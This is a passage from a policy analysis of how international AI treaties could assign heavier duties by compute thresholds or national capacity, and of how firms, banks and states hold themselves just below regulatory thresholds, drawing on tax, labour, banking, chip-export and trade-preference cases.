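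Most of this help would leave a country far below the line, because adapting an existing model takes little compute. Regional computing centres are an exception, because each large one adds a place where someone could train a dangerous model. Stauffacher gives a security reason for building them: in June 2026, attacks on data centres in the Gulf disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. But the more generous the access, the more countries would need to be able to supervise what happens in these centres.

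### One line for every state

Several treaty drafts set the same compute limits for all parties. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), set two thresholds. Above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, states would have to regulate developers, for example by requiring risk assessments and outside audits. Above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, they would ban all AI systems, including military ones. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, used about 38 times as much compute as the moratorium threshold.

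Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that other proposals started regulation at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Some added a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could train models, and one of these also banned all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Their own treaty has a single threshold, which would be set by AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would decide how to calculate compute, could add other measures, and could have a model's development paused if they found the risk unacceptable.

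This keeps the treaty flexible, but it also revives the complaint about rule-takers. Scholefield and colleagues list seven places that have such institutes or similar bodies, all of them rich: Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Scholefield and colleagues also mention a proposal for regional institutes to support states without their own, which would help only if those institutes also had a say in setting the number.

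*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the strictest recent draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and could use only methods on an approved list. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities.

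The limit on chips is meant to slow secret training. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At half that speed, a run of 10^22 FLOP would take about 15 days and one of 10^24 about four years. A developer could therefore cross the monitoring threshold on unmonitored hardware, but would take years to reach the ban.

Rules this strict would affect far more countries than Stauffacher's would. At the 2024 price that Erben and colleagues cite, a run of 10^22 FLOP cost about $7,000 and one of 10^21 about $700. A university in almost any country can afford $7,000. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require inspectors from the United States and China to be present at that university and approve the run in writing, unless it was exempt as a safe use, such as medical technology. The fairness argument for lighter duties is therefore much stronger when the threshold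 is 10^22 FLOP than when it is 10^26, which only a few companies can afford to cross.

Scher and colleagues also set the same limits for every party but give some parties more power. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and each member could veto changes to the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. They defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where AI development takes place and that a small council can act quickly. Council members would also pay the regular budget. This resembles the climate principle, since the strongest states pay more while every state obeys the same limits.

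### Differences within the Global South

A single tier for developing countries would group states with very different abilities. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, reject the idea that these countries form a single bloc or merely receive rules made by others. They sort countries into four types based on each country's priorities and five kinds of capability: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulatory institutions.

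| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for economic and social goals |
| Rule-balancing | The Association of Southeast Asian Nations | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Control over their own technology and rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Working through regional and international bodies |

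A single tier for developing countries would group Fiji with Saudi Arabia, whose oil company, Aramco, has a model on Epoch AI's list of those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Cai and Guan recommend phased governance for countries with little capacity. Their five kinds of capability are a more useful starting point for a legal tier than the label "developing". Their second dimension, national priorities, would be a poor basis for duties, because a government could then lighten its obligations by announcing different ones.

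Measures of national AI capacity can easily mislead. One directory lists 4,438 data centres in the United States, about 500 each in Germany and Britain, 369 in China and 260 in all of Africa. A treaty that ranked countries by number of data centres would put heavier duties on Germany than on China, although Chinese companies train some of the world's leading models. The count also ignores the size of each data centre and the kind of chips inside. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but this measure leaves out state funding.

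### Poor countries with powerful developers

The two approaches give the same answer for the United States, which is rich and has many frontier developers, and for South Sudan, which is neither rich nor a centre of AI. They give different answers for countries where income and AI capacity diverge. Iceland has a gross national income of $69,117 per person, about a hundred times South Sudan's, so a rule based on income would give it some of the heaviest duties, though no frontier developer is based there. China's income per person is roughly a sixth of America's at market exchange rates, so the same rule would give it lighter duties than the United States. China still calls itself a developing country, though it announced in 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment in WTO negotiations.

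The World Internet Conference's formula might still give China heavy duties, because technological capacity is one of its three criteria. The report also says that leading developers should be responsible for assessing and governing frontier models, and it calls for common safety limits for all countries. Its position on China may therefore be closer to Stauffacher's than its climate and trade precedents suggest.

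A harder case is a poor country that hosts a foreign developer. Suppose a country with an income of $3,000 per person and no AI regulator has cheap hydroelectric power, and a foreign company builds a data centre there and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The country scores low on development and on governance foundation. Its score on technological capacity depends on whether the company's chips count as the country's. It would therefore qualify for light duties on at least two of the three criteria, although its weak government is a reason for more supervision.

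Under the World Internet Conference's proposal, the developer would still be responsible for its model, but a state has to enforce that responsibility, and this state cannot. That would give other developers a reason to move there. Stauffacher's treaty would cover the model if the threshold were set at 10^26 and the model's abilities were far enough ahead of earlier systems. Scher and colleagues would ban the training run outright.

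Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years. These are guesses based on the gaps between models in 2025, and catching up with today's models is different from building a catastrophic one. Still, they suggest that a decades-long exemption, like those developing countries have had in other treaties, would be far too long.

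A country can also gain AI capacity without becoming richer, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Its developers could then afford a model that had been too expensive, but a review based on national income would not move the country to a higher tier.

AI capacity seems a better basis than development for duties to prevent harm, such as supervising large training runs and protecting dangerous models from theft. Development is a better basis for deciding who pays. The climate treaties already make allowances for the least developed countries and small island states in reporting, finance and capacity-building. The World Internet Conference points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical help. An AI treaty could require every host of a large computing cluster to admit inspectors, while richer members paid for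 the inspections and trained local staff.

Payments would need their own graduation rule, because some recipients will eventually be able to pay. The World Internet Conference has an unusual proposal to ease the debts of countries that reach agreed targets for AI development. Graduation normally means losing some benefits just as a country succeeds, and debt relief at that point would offset part of the loss.

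### Which proposals say how a state moves up

The World Internet Conference proposes tiers of responsibility for states but no rule for moving between them. It also proposes continuous assessment of countries, with consequences for their reputation, but this would mainly measure whether they take part and comply, not whether they now belong in a higher tier. The other proposals don't need a list of countries because a training run or a finished system triggers the duties.

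| Proposal | What triggers heavier duties | Line | Who reviews or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference | Development, technological capacity and governance foundation | None stated | Not stated |
| Stauffacher | A system with enough compute and exceptional capability | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, plus a capability test | The UN scientific panel reviews it |
| Miotti | A system above the line | 10^21 FLOP for regulation, 10^24 for a ban | The parties, at least once a year, and later an international agency |
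| Scholefield and colleagues | A model above the line | Left to AI safety institutes | AI safety institutes |
| Scher and colleagues | A planned training run | 10^22 FLOP for approval, 10^24 for a ban | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

An automatic trigger avoids arguments about whether a country is still developing, but it can take effect before the country is ready. A government that has never supervised a large training run would need laws, secure offices and trained inspectors by the time the first one began. Stauffacher's assistance programme could prepare it, but the help would have to reach likely hosts of large clusters before any developer asked to build there.

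Governments had a chance to discuss this at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions no proposal there for differentiated duties. It describes a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and encourage shared safety baselines but could not bind the United States or China. The UN scientific panel's preliminary report found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary, so a treaty would still have few binding duties to divide among states.

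The plan could reduce some of the costs that the fairness argument is based on. With common evaluation methods, a developer in a poorer country could test a model once and use the results under several countries' laws. Costa Rica suggested a minimum version by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports. Countries would then at least describe AI systems in the same terms, which they would need to do before agreeing on when a country should move up a tier.

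## Whether actors hold themselves below a threshold

An actor that knows where heavier duties begin may try to stay just below that threshold. Any graduation rule gives some actors this motive, whether it measures training compute, revenue or national income. Economists have usually found this behaviour when they looked for it among taxpayers, employers and banks, though in one much-cited case most of the effect was in the reported figures rather than in actual behaviour.

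### How a notch empties the space above it

Suppose the upper tier of an AI law starts at 10^25 FLOP and costs every developer that enters it $20 million. Suppose also that a developer earns an extra $10 million for each additional 10^25 FLOP, up to the model size it would have chosen without the law.

Without the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Developer X would have used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Crossing the threshold would earn it $12 million but cost it $20 million, so it trains a model just below the threshold and avoids a net loss of $8 million. Developer Y would have used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Crossing earns it $40 million, so it crosses and is $20 million better off after paying the same cost.

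A developer that would have chosen exactly 3 × 10^25 FLOP breaks even by crossing the 10^25 threshold. Developers whose preferred size is between those two figures do better by training just under the threshold, so nobody trains a model in that range. The range is threefold because a developer that crosses must gain enough to cover the whole $20 million. If X holds back, it starts the next year with less revenue and less experience of large training runs, so a fixed threshold may keep it small for longer than one year's figures suggest.

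Income taxes usually avoid this problem by applying a higher rate only to the income above a threshold, so the tax bill rises gradually. Economists call such a change of rate a kink. Pakistan's income tax in the mid-2000s had notches instead, because the higher rate applied to a person's entire income. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, used this system to develop a method for studying how people respond to notches.

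When a self-employed Pakistani's income went over 300,000 rupees, the tax rate on all of it rose by 2.5 percentage points, so one extra rupee of income added about 7,500 rupees of tax. Someone who earned 305,000 rupees had to work more than someone who earned 300,000 and took home less. Kleven and Waseem call the range just above such a jump, or notch, "strictly dominated", because nobody has a reason to be in it, however little they mind paying tax. A notch can therefore move people who would ignore an ordinary change in the tax rate.

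### Measuring the crowd below the line

To estimate bunching, an economist has to work out how many actors would have been just below the line if it had not existed. Kleven and Waseem sorted taxpayers into bins 100 rupees wide and set aside the bins near each notch. They then fitted a smooth curve to the remaining bins and extended it across the gap. The excess is the number of taxpayers below the notch minus the number that the curve predicts there. It is related to the size of the response by a simple approximation:

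B ≈ h × (1 − a) × Δ

B is the excess number of actors below the line, and h is the number per bin that the curve predicts at the line. Δ is the average distance, in bins, that the actors who responded moved down. The last term, a, is the share of actors who don't move even though moving would benefit them. We can estimate a from the strictly dominated range, because only actors who have failed to respond should still be there.

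Suppose the curve predicts 100 firms per bin, but the bin just below the line has 300. In the dominated range, 60 firms remain for every 100 predicted. Then the excess, B, is 200, a is 0.6, and Δ is 200 ÷ (100 × 0.4), or 5 bins. If every firm had responded, the excess would have been 500.

Kleven and Waseem had about a million tax returns for each year from 2006 to 2008. Self-employed taxpayers clustered below every notch, and more of them did so where the tax increase was larger. Yet between 50 and 80 per cent of the self-employed in the dominated ranges stayed there, as did about 90 per cent of wage earners. People who had filed returns before were less likely to make this mistake, which suggests that many of the others did not understand the tax schedule. The published version of the study, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013), concludes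 that the response would have been extremely large without such frictions. A company that plans a training run for months and employs lawyers is much less likely to overlook a threshold than a self-employed taxpayer in Pakistan.

Rounding can make people appear to be holding themselves below a threshold when they are not. Almost 60 per cent of the self-employed reported their income in whole thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so some people would have reported exactly 300,000 rupees even without a notch there. Kleven and Waseem corrected for this by measuring how many people reported similar round numbers with no notch, such as 250,000.

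### Shrinking, misreporting and splitting up

An actor can stay below a threshold by becoming smaller, by reporting a smaller figure, or by dividing itself or its activities into parts that each fall below. If a developer trains a smaller and less capable model, customers lose something, but no dangerous model goes unsupervised. If it trains the model it wanted and reports a lower figure, the risk is the same and the regulator does not know about it. Splitting the work between two companies has a similar result, although it may be legal. We cannot tell which of these happened by counting the actors just below the threshold.

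Kleven and Waseem could partly separate real changes in earnings from misreporting. Employers in Pakistan reported wages directly to the tax authority, so employees could not easily understate them. Bunching in these wage figures was about two-thirds as large as bunching in total taxable income, so roughly two-thirds of the wage earners' response was probably a real change in earnings.

They also found people moving income between categories, which is the nearest equivalent in their data to splitting up. People who got less than half of their income from self-employment paid the lower wage-earner rates on all their income. Many taxpayers reported a self-employment share just below half, and far fewer reported one just above it. Many others reported exactly 50 per cent, which put them in the higher-taxed group. They may have entered the same amount for both kinds of income, or misread the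 rule while trying to qualify for the lower rates.

### French firms with 49 employees

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the Labour Ministry detailed information about its staff, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated the cost of these laws from data on all French firms between 1995 and 2007.

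In most economies, the number of firms falls with size according to a power law, which forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. The French data showed a bulge just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, after which the straight line resumed at a lower level. A one-off cost of reaching 50 would explain the bulge. The lower line suggested that firms above 50 were also smaller than they would otherwise have been, as if the laws had made each worker more expensive.

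Garicano and colleagues calculated that the laws had the same effect as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They estimated the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, given how little French wages fall when firms want fewer workers, and at 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers bore most of the cost, while small firms gained.

These estimates rely on the number of employees that firms reported in their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated firm sizes from social security records, in which employers list every worker individually, and the peak at 49 disappeared. The tax return asks for a headcount, while the main social security figure converts part-time jobs into full-time equivalents. This difference does not explain the result, because a headcount from the social security records has no peak either.

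Whether a firm legally needed a works council depended on its number of full-time equivalents, not the number it declared on its tax return. In 2015, the duty arose only after a firm had reached 50 full-time equivalents in at least 12 months of the previous three years. Almost nobody outside the firm could check this, because workers and unions could not see the details of everyone's contracts and even the government's records were incomplete. Askenazy and colleagues found that, in practice, whether firms had works councils and profit-sharing schemes depended on the size they had declared. According to a summary by the French research institute IPP, firms appear to have lost little by declaring a false number.

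Avoiding the duties saved a firm paid working hours and money. A works council's three elected members each had 20 paid hours a month for council business, and the council received 0.2 per cent of the payroll. A firm with a payroll of €2 million would therefore save 720 hours and €4,000 a year, plus the cost of sharing profits.

Askenazy and colleagues also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on their growth. The estimated loss of 3.4 per cent of GDP, about €92 billion in 2019, is therefore probably too high, because it assumes that firms reported their true size and obeyed the law. The peak remains good evidence that employers cared about the threshold, but most seem to have responded by under-reporting their headcount, which was cheaper than turning away workers.

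In AI, a regulator can check a company's revenue or the size of a training run against other records. Rules about which activities count towards the total are easier for a company to interpret in its own favour, much like the French rules on part-time and temporary staff.

### Banks at the end of the year

For the largest banks, moving down one band of the systemic-importance score reduces the capital requirement by at least half a percentage point, according to SUERF, a European network for financial research. Because supervisors rely mostly on year-end figures, a bank near the edge of a band can cut back some of its business in December and rebuild it in January.

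Large European banks do shrink at year-end. Investment Executive reported on a study that estimated their scores every quarter and found a large, systematic fall at year-end. In some cases the fall was enough to lower a bank's capital requirement, and a few banks appeared to have stayed off the list in some years. The European Central Bank found that repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing against securities, fell sharply at year-end in figures from 22 large banks. ECB (2023) describes the jumps between bands as a possible motive.

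Banks have other reasons to adjust their accounts in December, so a year-end dip does not by itself show that they are avoiding the capital rule. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found larger cuts at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. In research for the Basel Committee, Naylor, Corrias and Welz attributed about half of the year-end fall in privately traded derivatives to the rule. That half was €30 trillion, about 5 per cent of worldwide activity. This figure is the face value used to calculate payments on the contracts, and the sums at risk are far smaller.

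The banks do hold fewer derivatives on the reporting date, but only temporarily, so supervisors who rely on that date get a misleading picture of the rest of the year.

Under the banking score, one bank's avoidance can also encourage another's. The score measures each bank's share of a worldwide total, so it rises when competitors shrink, which gives the bank more reason to shrink too. A relative threshold for AI could have a similar effect. If the threshold were one tenth of the largest training run and the leading laboratory chose a smaller run, the threshold would fall for everyone else.

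### National income near aid thresholds

Governments can have similar motives. Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) note in *Does it pay to be poor?* that donors group countries by their economic statistics and offer the poorer groups more aid on easier terms. Some governments can influence those statistics, and one that depends on aid may prefer a figure that keeps its country in a poorer group.

A government can keep its recorded income low without falsifying anything by putting off updates to its national accounts. In 2010 Ghana updated the method and base year of its accounts, and its measured GDP rose by about 60 per cent. The change moved Ghana from the World Bank's low-income group to the lower-middle-income group, although its people had not become richer. Ghana published the higher figure despite the risk of losing aid, so aid is clearly not the only consideration, and a larger economy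 also impresses voters and lenders.

Bunching is harder to establish among countries than among firms. France has thousands of firms with 40 to 60 employees, but only a handful of countries are near a given income threshold in any one year. If a treaty tied AI duties to national income, countries could therefore underreport their income without anyone being able to prove it statistically.

### Chips and platforms near legal limits

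Nvidia's response to American export controls is a clear example of a company designing a product to fall below a legal limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia openly presented the A800 as complying with the export rules.

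A year later, the government removed the condition on data exchange and tightened the rules on processing performance, which brought the A800 under export controls. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its performance score was 2,368, about 1 per cent below one of the new limits (2,400). In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export the H20 as well.

Nvidia's intention was public, so no statistical test is necessary here. The A800 also shows why it matters which quantity a rule measures. Nvidia gave up the feature whose loss hurt its customers least and kept the processing power, so the chip was legally outside the category but still useful for training AI. Nvidia conceded more with the H20, which had far less processing power than the company's best chips.

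The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to count their own users and publish the monthly average over the previous six months. Heavier duties begin at 45 million users. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million in February 2024, and that August it would say only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. Reporting a figure 9 per cent below the threshold does not show that Telegram miscounted, since some platforms are bound to be about that size.

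In two other cases, the European Commission rejected a platform's count. The pornography site Pornhub had reported 33 million users, but the Commission put it in the upper tier in December 2023. The online fashion shop Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million should count, because outside sellers accounted for only part of its sales. The EU's General Court rejected that argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen the outside sellers' products. Both disputes were about what to count, and neither company was hiding its size as French employers did. Disputes over training compute will probably also be about what to count.

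### What is known about AI training

The expectation that AI developers will avoid crossing thresholds rests on their incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the law can measure training compute in several defensible ways, so companies have a reason to choose one that keeps a model just under the threshold. Regulators would then feel obliged to audit training practices, at considerable cost to both sides and with no matching gain in safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer no data on how often this happens, and the bunching studies described above do not cover AI, so whether training runs cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is an open question.

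Public data are too imprecise to show whether developers keep their models just below a threshold. Epoch AI lists 22 models that it thinks were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but for which it cannot rule out more. They are listed because their compute is uncertain, so they are not evidence of a cluster just under the threshold. When Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that size, a model trained with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP could be estimated as low as 0.36 × 10^25 or as high as 1.76 × 10^25, so a real cluster just below the threshold would be spread across both sides of it. The list also ends in mid-2025, before the EU's duties for models above the threshold began to apply.

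The EU's AI Office is better placed to test whether developers hold themselves below the threshold. It can ask the provider of an ordinary model for technical documentation, which must include the computing resources used in training, unless the model is exempt as open-source. With exact figures from enough developers, it could compare models released before and after the duties began, or models sold in Europe with those sold only elsewhere. Even then, with a few dozen models a year, it could detect only a large effect.

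A medium-sized company near the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has more reason to stay below it than a leading laboratory near California's threshold of 10^26. At the 2024 price that Erben and colleagues cite, if the upper tier's obligations cost a developer $2 million, they would add more than a quarter to the price of a 10^25 FLOP run but less than 3 per cent to the price of a 10^26 FLOP run.

A single model that used less compute than its predecessor is not evidence of avoidance. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. But both models were probably well above the EU's threshold, so the smaller run would not have reduced OpenAI's obligations there, and California had not yet enacted its 10^26 threshold. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. A smaller model is faster and cheaper to run for customers,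 and spending more on the later stages of training may have produced better results. To show avoidance, a researcher would need to find a pattern across many models near a threshold, and only where crossing it brings added obligations.

A model below the threshold may also be just as capable as one above it, because developers can gain capability without using compute that a law counts.

### Gradual duties

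If the cost of moving up rose gradually, an actor near the line would gain much less by stopping below it. Suppose the law in the earlier example charged developers $5 million for each 10^25 FLOP above the line, up to the same $20 million maximum. Developer X would gain $12 million by crossing and pay $6 million, so it would train the model it wanted. Developer Y would still pay $20 million.

Pakistan did something similar in 2008 when it gave wage earners the option of a tax schedule with kinks, which removed the notches for anyone who chose the cheaper option. Kleven and Waseem found that the crowds below the old notches disappeared, except for a small one at 500,000 rupees, where a separate rule still excused people from filing a return. The new kinks caused little or no bunching, even though taxpayers just above them paid between 20 and 60 per cent on each extra rupee.

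This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because it compares the same tax system before and after the change. But the data cover only the first year of a complicated reform, and about a fifth of the people who should have used the new schedule used the old one. The reform also left out the self-employed, who had responded more strongly to the notches. And some AI duties, such as accident reporting, cannot be phased in.

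### Averaging over a period

Averaging scores over the year makes temporary reductions less rewarding. Suppose a bank scores 250 for three quarters and cuts its score to 220 for the fourth. If the rule uses the year-end score, the bank falls below the threshold of 230 and needs less capital. Its average is 242.5, so an averaging rule would keep it in the higher band. To bring the average below 230, it would have to cut its fourth-quarter score to under 170.

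In a study covered by Investment Executive, researchers recommended making more use of averages. Central Banking's *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reported that the committee had proposed reforms after its own research also found window dressing.

Averaging is of little use for a compute threshold, because a model's training compute is a total that does not go back down. It works better for revenue and user numbers, but it delays a fast-growing company's graduation. A laboratory with revenues of $50 million, $200 million and $800 million in three successive years would average $350 million. It would exceed California's $500 million threshold on its latest year alone, but not on the three-year average. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this delay by adding up spending over 36 months. A company cannot lower that total by moving an expense from one month to another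 within the period.

### A second test

Adding another measure can make avoidance harder or easier, depending on how the law combines the two. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with the duties applying to a developer that meets either one. Developers can reduce one by increasing the other, so a company that kept its compute low might still exceed the cost threshold. Each measure also helps check the other. For instance, a developer that buys a service from another company may not know how much compute the supplier used, but it knows what it paid.

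California's heaviest duties apply only to companies that meet both a compute and a revenue threshold, so a company can escape them by staying below either one. The American chip rule of 2022 also required two conditions, and Nvidia had to change only one feature of the A100 to avoid it. A law that applied when either condition was met would be harder to avoid, but it would cover more companies that pose little risk.

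### Counting affiliates and partners together

Besides the rules that add affiliates' finances together, Ball and Ramakrishnan point to more general legal tools against splitting a company to stay below a threshold. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" to hold owners responsible for a company they control, and can treat several related companies as one in a bankruptcy.

SB 53's rule on affiliates covers only companies under common control, so it would not combine the revenues of two independent companies that built a model together. Casper and colleagues would define a developer to include separate companies in a formal partnership, so that everything they spend on the same model counts together. They also want developers to submit itemised accounts that an auditor can check, with reasons for anything left out. This addresses the weakness that Askenazy and colleagues found in France, where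 almost nobody could check the employer's figure.

Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers, when measuring themselves against a threshold. If this work counted, a company close to the threshold could stay below it by doing less safety testing. But excluding it would give developers a reason to label ordinary improvements as safety work, so each exclusion would need a justification that an auditor could examine.

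## What happened when countries were moved out of trade preferences

Trade policy has the longest record of moving states between tiers. The United States and the European Union have both removed countries from their schemes under the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP). They wrote very different graduation rules, and economists have studied how some of the removed countries behaved afterwards.

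### Preferences and the Enabling Clause

Countries that grant GSP preferences ask for no tariff cuts in return. The United States charged no tariff on the products it covered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1395 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) suspends the tariff on products it lists as non-sensitive and cuts it by 3.5 percentage points on most sensitive ones. Textiles and clothing get a 20 per cent cut, so importers pay 9.6 per cent on a shirt with a normal tariff of 12 per cent. A country that loses this preference loses an advantage of 2.4 percentage points, which hurts factories with thin margins but doesn't close the European market to them.

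Preferences conflict with a basic rule of world trade, under which a country must offer all its trading partners the lowest tariff it offers any of them. Governments adopted a temporary waiver from the rule in 1971, according to the United Nations, and a lasting exception, the Enabling Clause, in 1979. The clause, which the WTO inherited from the earlier trade treaty, also allows special treatment for the least developed countries.

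Paragraph 7 of the clause introduced graduation. In it, developing countries accept that they should become more able to make concessions as their economies develop, and that they would then expect to take a fuller part in the treaty's rights and obligations. The paragraph sets no income figure, test, decision-maker or date, so each donor had to write its own rule for when countries would leave its preferences. Countries still decided for themselves whether they counted as developing under the trade treaty.

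### The American scheme

The American scheme had an income ceiling, a limit on each product and a broad presidential power. Under the income ceiling, set in the section of the U.S. Code titled *Designation of beneficiary developing countries*, the president must end a country's preferences on 1 January of the second year after determining that it has become "high income" in the World Bank's statistics. In 2025 the World Bank put the high-income line at about $13,900 of national income per person.

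The product limit, in the U.S. Code's *Customs Duties* title, could apply to much poorer countries. A country lost duty-free entry for a product if its yearly sales of that product to the United States exceeded a set value, or if it supplied at least half of American imports of the product. The set value was $75 million in 1996 and rose by $5 million a year, reaching $195 million in 2020. The law calls this a "competitive need limitation", on the theory that a country able to sell so much no longer needs help. The least developed countries and the African countries in a separate preference programme were exempt.

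This limit is a notch. Suppose a country's sales of a product with a 5 per cent tariff rise from $194 million to $196 million. The country loses duty-free entry for all $196 million, and its buyers then pay almost $10 million a year in tariffs. Countries are less able than companies to stay just below such a limit, because many firms may share the sales and none of them controls the total. An AI developer could do so more easily, because it chooses the size of its own training run.

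The president could waive the limit after taking advice from the US International Trade Commission. He had to give "great weight" to whether the country opened its markets to American goods and protected intellectual property. He could also withdraw a country's preferences altogether with 60 days' notice, after considering factors such as its level of development and its treatment of workers.

In 2019, President Trump used the broader power both to graduate Turkey and to penalize India in a trade dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Generalized System of Preferences (GSP)* (2019), he removed Turkey because its income had risen and its exports had diversified, although the World Bank still placed it one group below high income. He removed India because it had not assured the United States of fair access to its market. In *Furthering Development or Political Interests*,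 the Indian research group CUTS complains that many of the scheme's conditions have little to do with a country's economic position. One of them excludes countries that seize American property without compensation.

The American scheme has not been in force since Congress let it expire on 31 December 2020, and the U.S. Code's *Date of Termination* (2026) section still had that end date in April 2026. In September 2026 a government funding law extended the separate programmes for African nations and Haiti to the end of 2028, according to Law360's *US Extends Trade Programs With African Countries, Haiti*.

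### The removal of four Asian exporters in 1989

The best-known American graduation predates the current income rule. In January 1988 the Reagan administration announced that Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan would lose their preferences at the start of 1989. Together they supplied more than half of the scheme's duty-free imports. American officials argued that the four had become competitive enough to do without the preferences.

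South Korea and Taiwan were still well below the income ceiling of the time, about $8,500 per person, so the administration used its discretion to remove them. Under today's mandatory rule alone, South Korea would have kept its preferences until the late 1990s, because the World Bank did not class it as a high-income country until the middle of that decade. A rule based only on income would have left the preferences in place well after Korean manufacturers could compete with American ones.

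The administration also had a commercial reason to act. The United States had just run a record trade deficit, much of it with East Asia, and Congress was working on a bill to get tougher on countries that exported far more than they imported. The four had little recourse, since preferences are voluntary and the donor can withdraw them. Their development and the deficit both favored removal, and the law did not require the president to separate the two reasons, so it is hard to say how much each influenced the decision.

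### The European scheme

The EU's new law on trade preferences takes effect on 1 January 2027, replacing a 2012 regulation, and runs for ten years. EEAS's *The New EU Generalised Scheme of Preferences* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, lists 65 beneficiary countries. Forty-six are least developed countries, which can sell everything except arms to the EU duty-free. Eleven get the standard preferences. The other eight are in GSP+, which removes tariffs on most of the products that the standard preferences cover. In return, they must carry out 32 international conventions on subjects such as labour rights and the environment.

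A country leaves the standard scheme when the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income or high-income for three years in a row. The upper-middle-income group began at about $4,500 per person in 2025, roughly a third of the American ceiling. The change takes effect at the start of the second calendar year after the country stops qualifying. Isidoro Maroto explains that Indonesia was upper-middle-income in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it leaves on 1 January 2027 under the matching rule in the old regulation. A country can also leave because it has signed a trade agreement with the EU that gives it equal or better access, as Kenya has.

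The EU graduates products in broad groups, such as footwear. It divides a country's average sales of a group over three years by EU imports of the same products from all beneficiaries. The country loses its preference for the group if this share is above 47 per cent. The threshold is 37 per cent for textiles and clothing, and 17.5 per cent for live plants, oils and fats, and minerals. The Commission reviews the list every three years. According to the law's preamble, the three-year test is meant to prevent a country from losing its preference because of one exceptional year.

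Because the threshold is a share, one country's graduation can cause another's. Suppose countries A, B and C sell the EU €40 million, €35 million and €25 million of footwear. A's share is 40 per cent, which is below the threshold. If B then becomes too rich for the scheme and leaves, the total falls to €65 million and A's share rises to about 62 per cent. A loses its preference even though its sales haven't changed. The Commission faced this problem when China left the scheme in 2015, and raised the general threshold from 17.5 to 57 per cent. The new law lowers it to 47 per cent but lets the Commission adjust it when the list of countries changes. An AI treaty that ranked its members by their share of total computing power would need a similar correction. Otherwise, the withdrawal of one large member could push several small ones up a tier.

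| | United States, until 2020 | European Union, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Income line | High income | Upper-middle income or above, three years running |
| Product line | $195 million in 2020, or half of US imports of the product | 47, 37 or 17.5 per cent of imports from all beneficiaries, averaged over three years |
| Who decides | The president, who may waive the product limit or remove a country below the income line | The Commission, applying published figures |
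| Shortest notice for a country | 60 days, or a full calendar year if it crosses the income line | A full calendar year if it crosses the income line |
| Way back for a product | The president may restore it if sales fall below the limit | The Commission may restore it at a three-yearly review |

### India's case against the drug preferences

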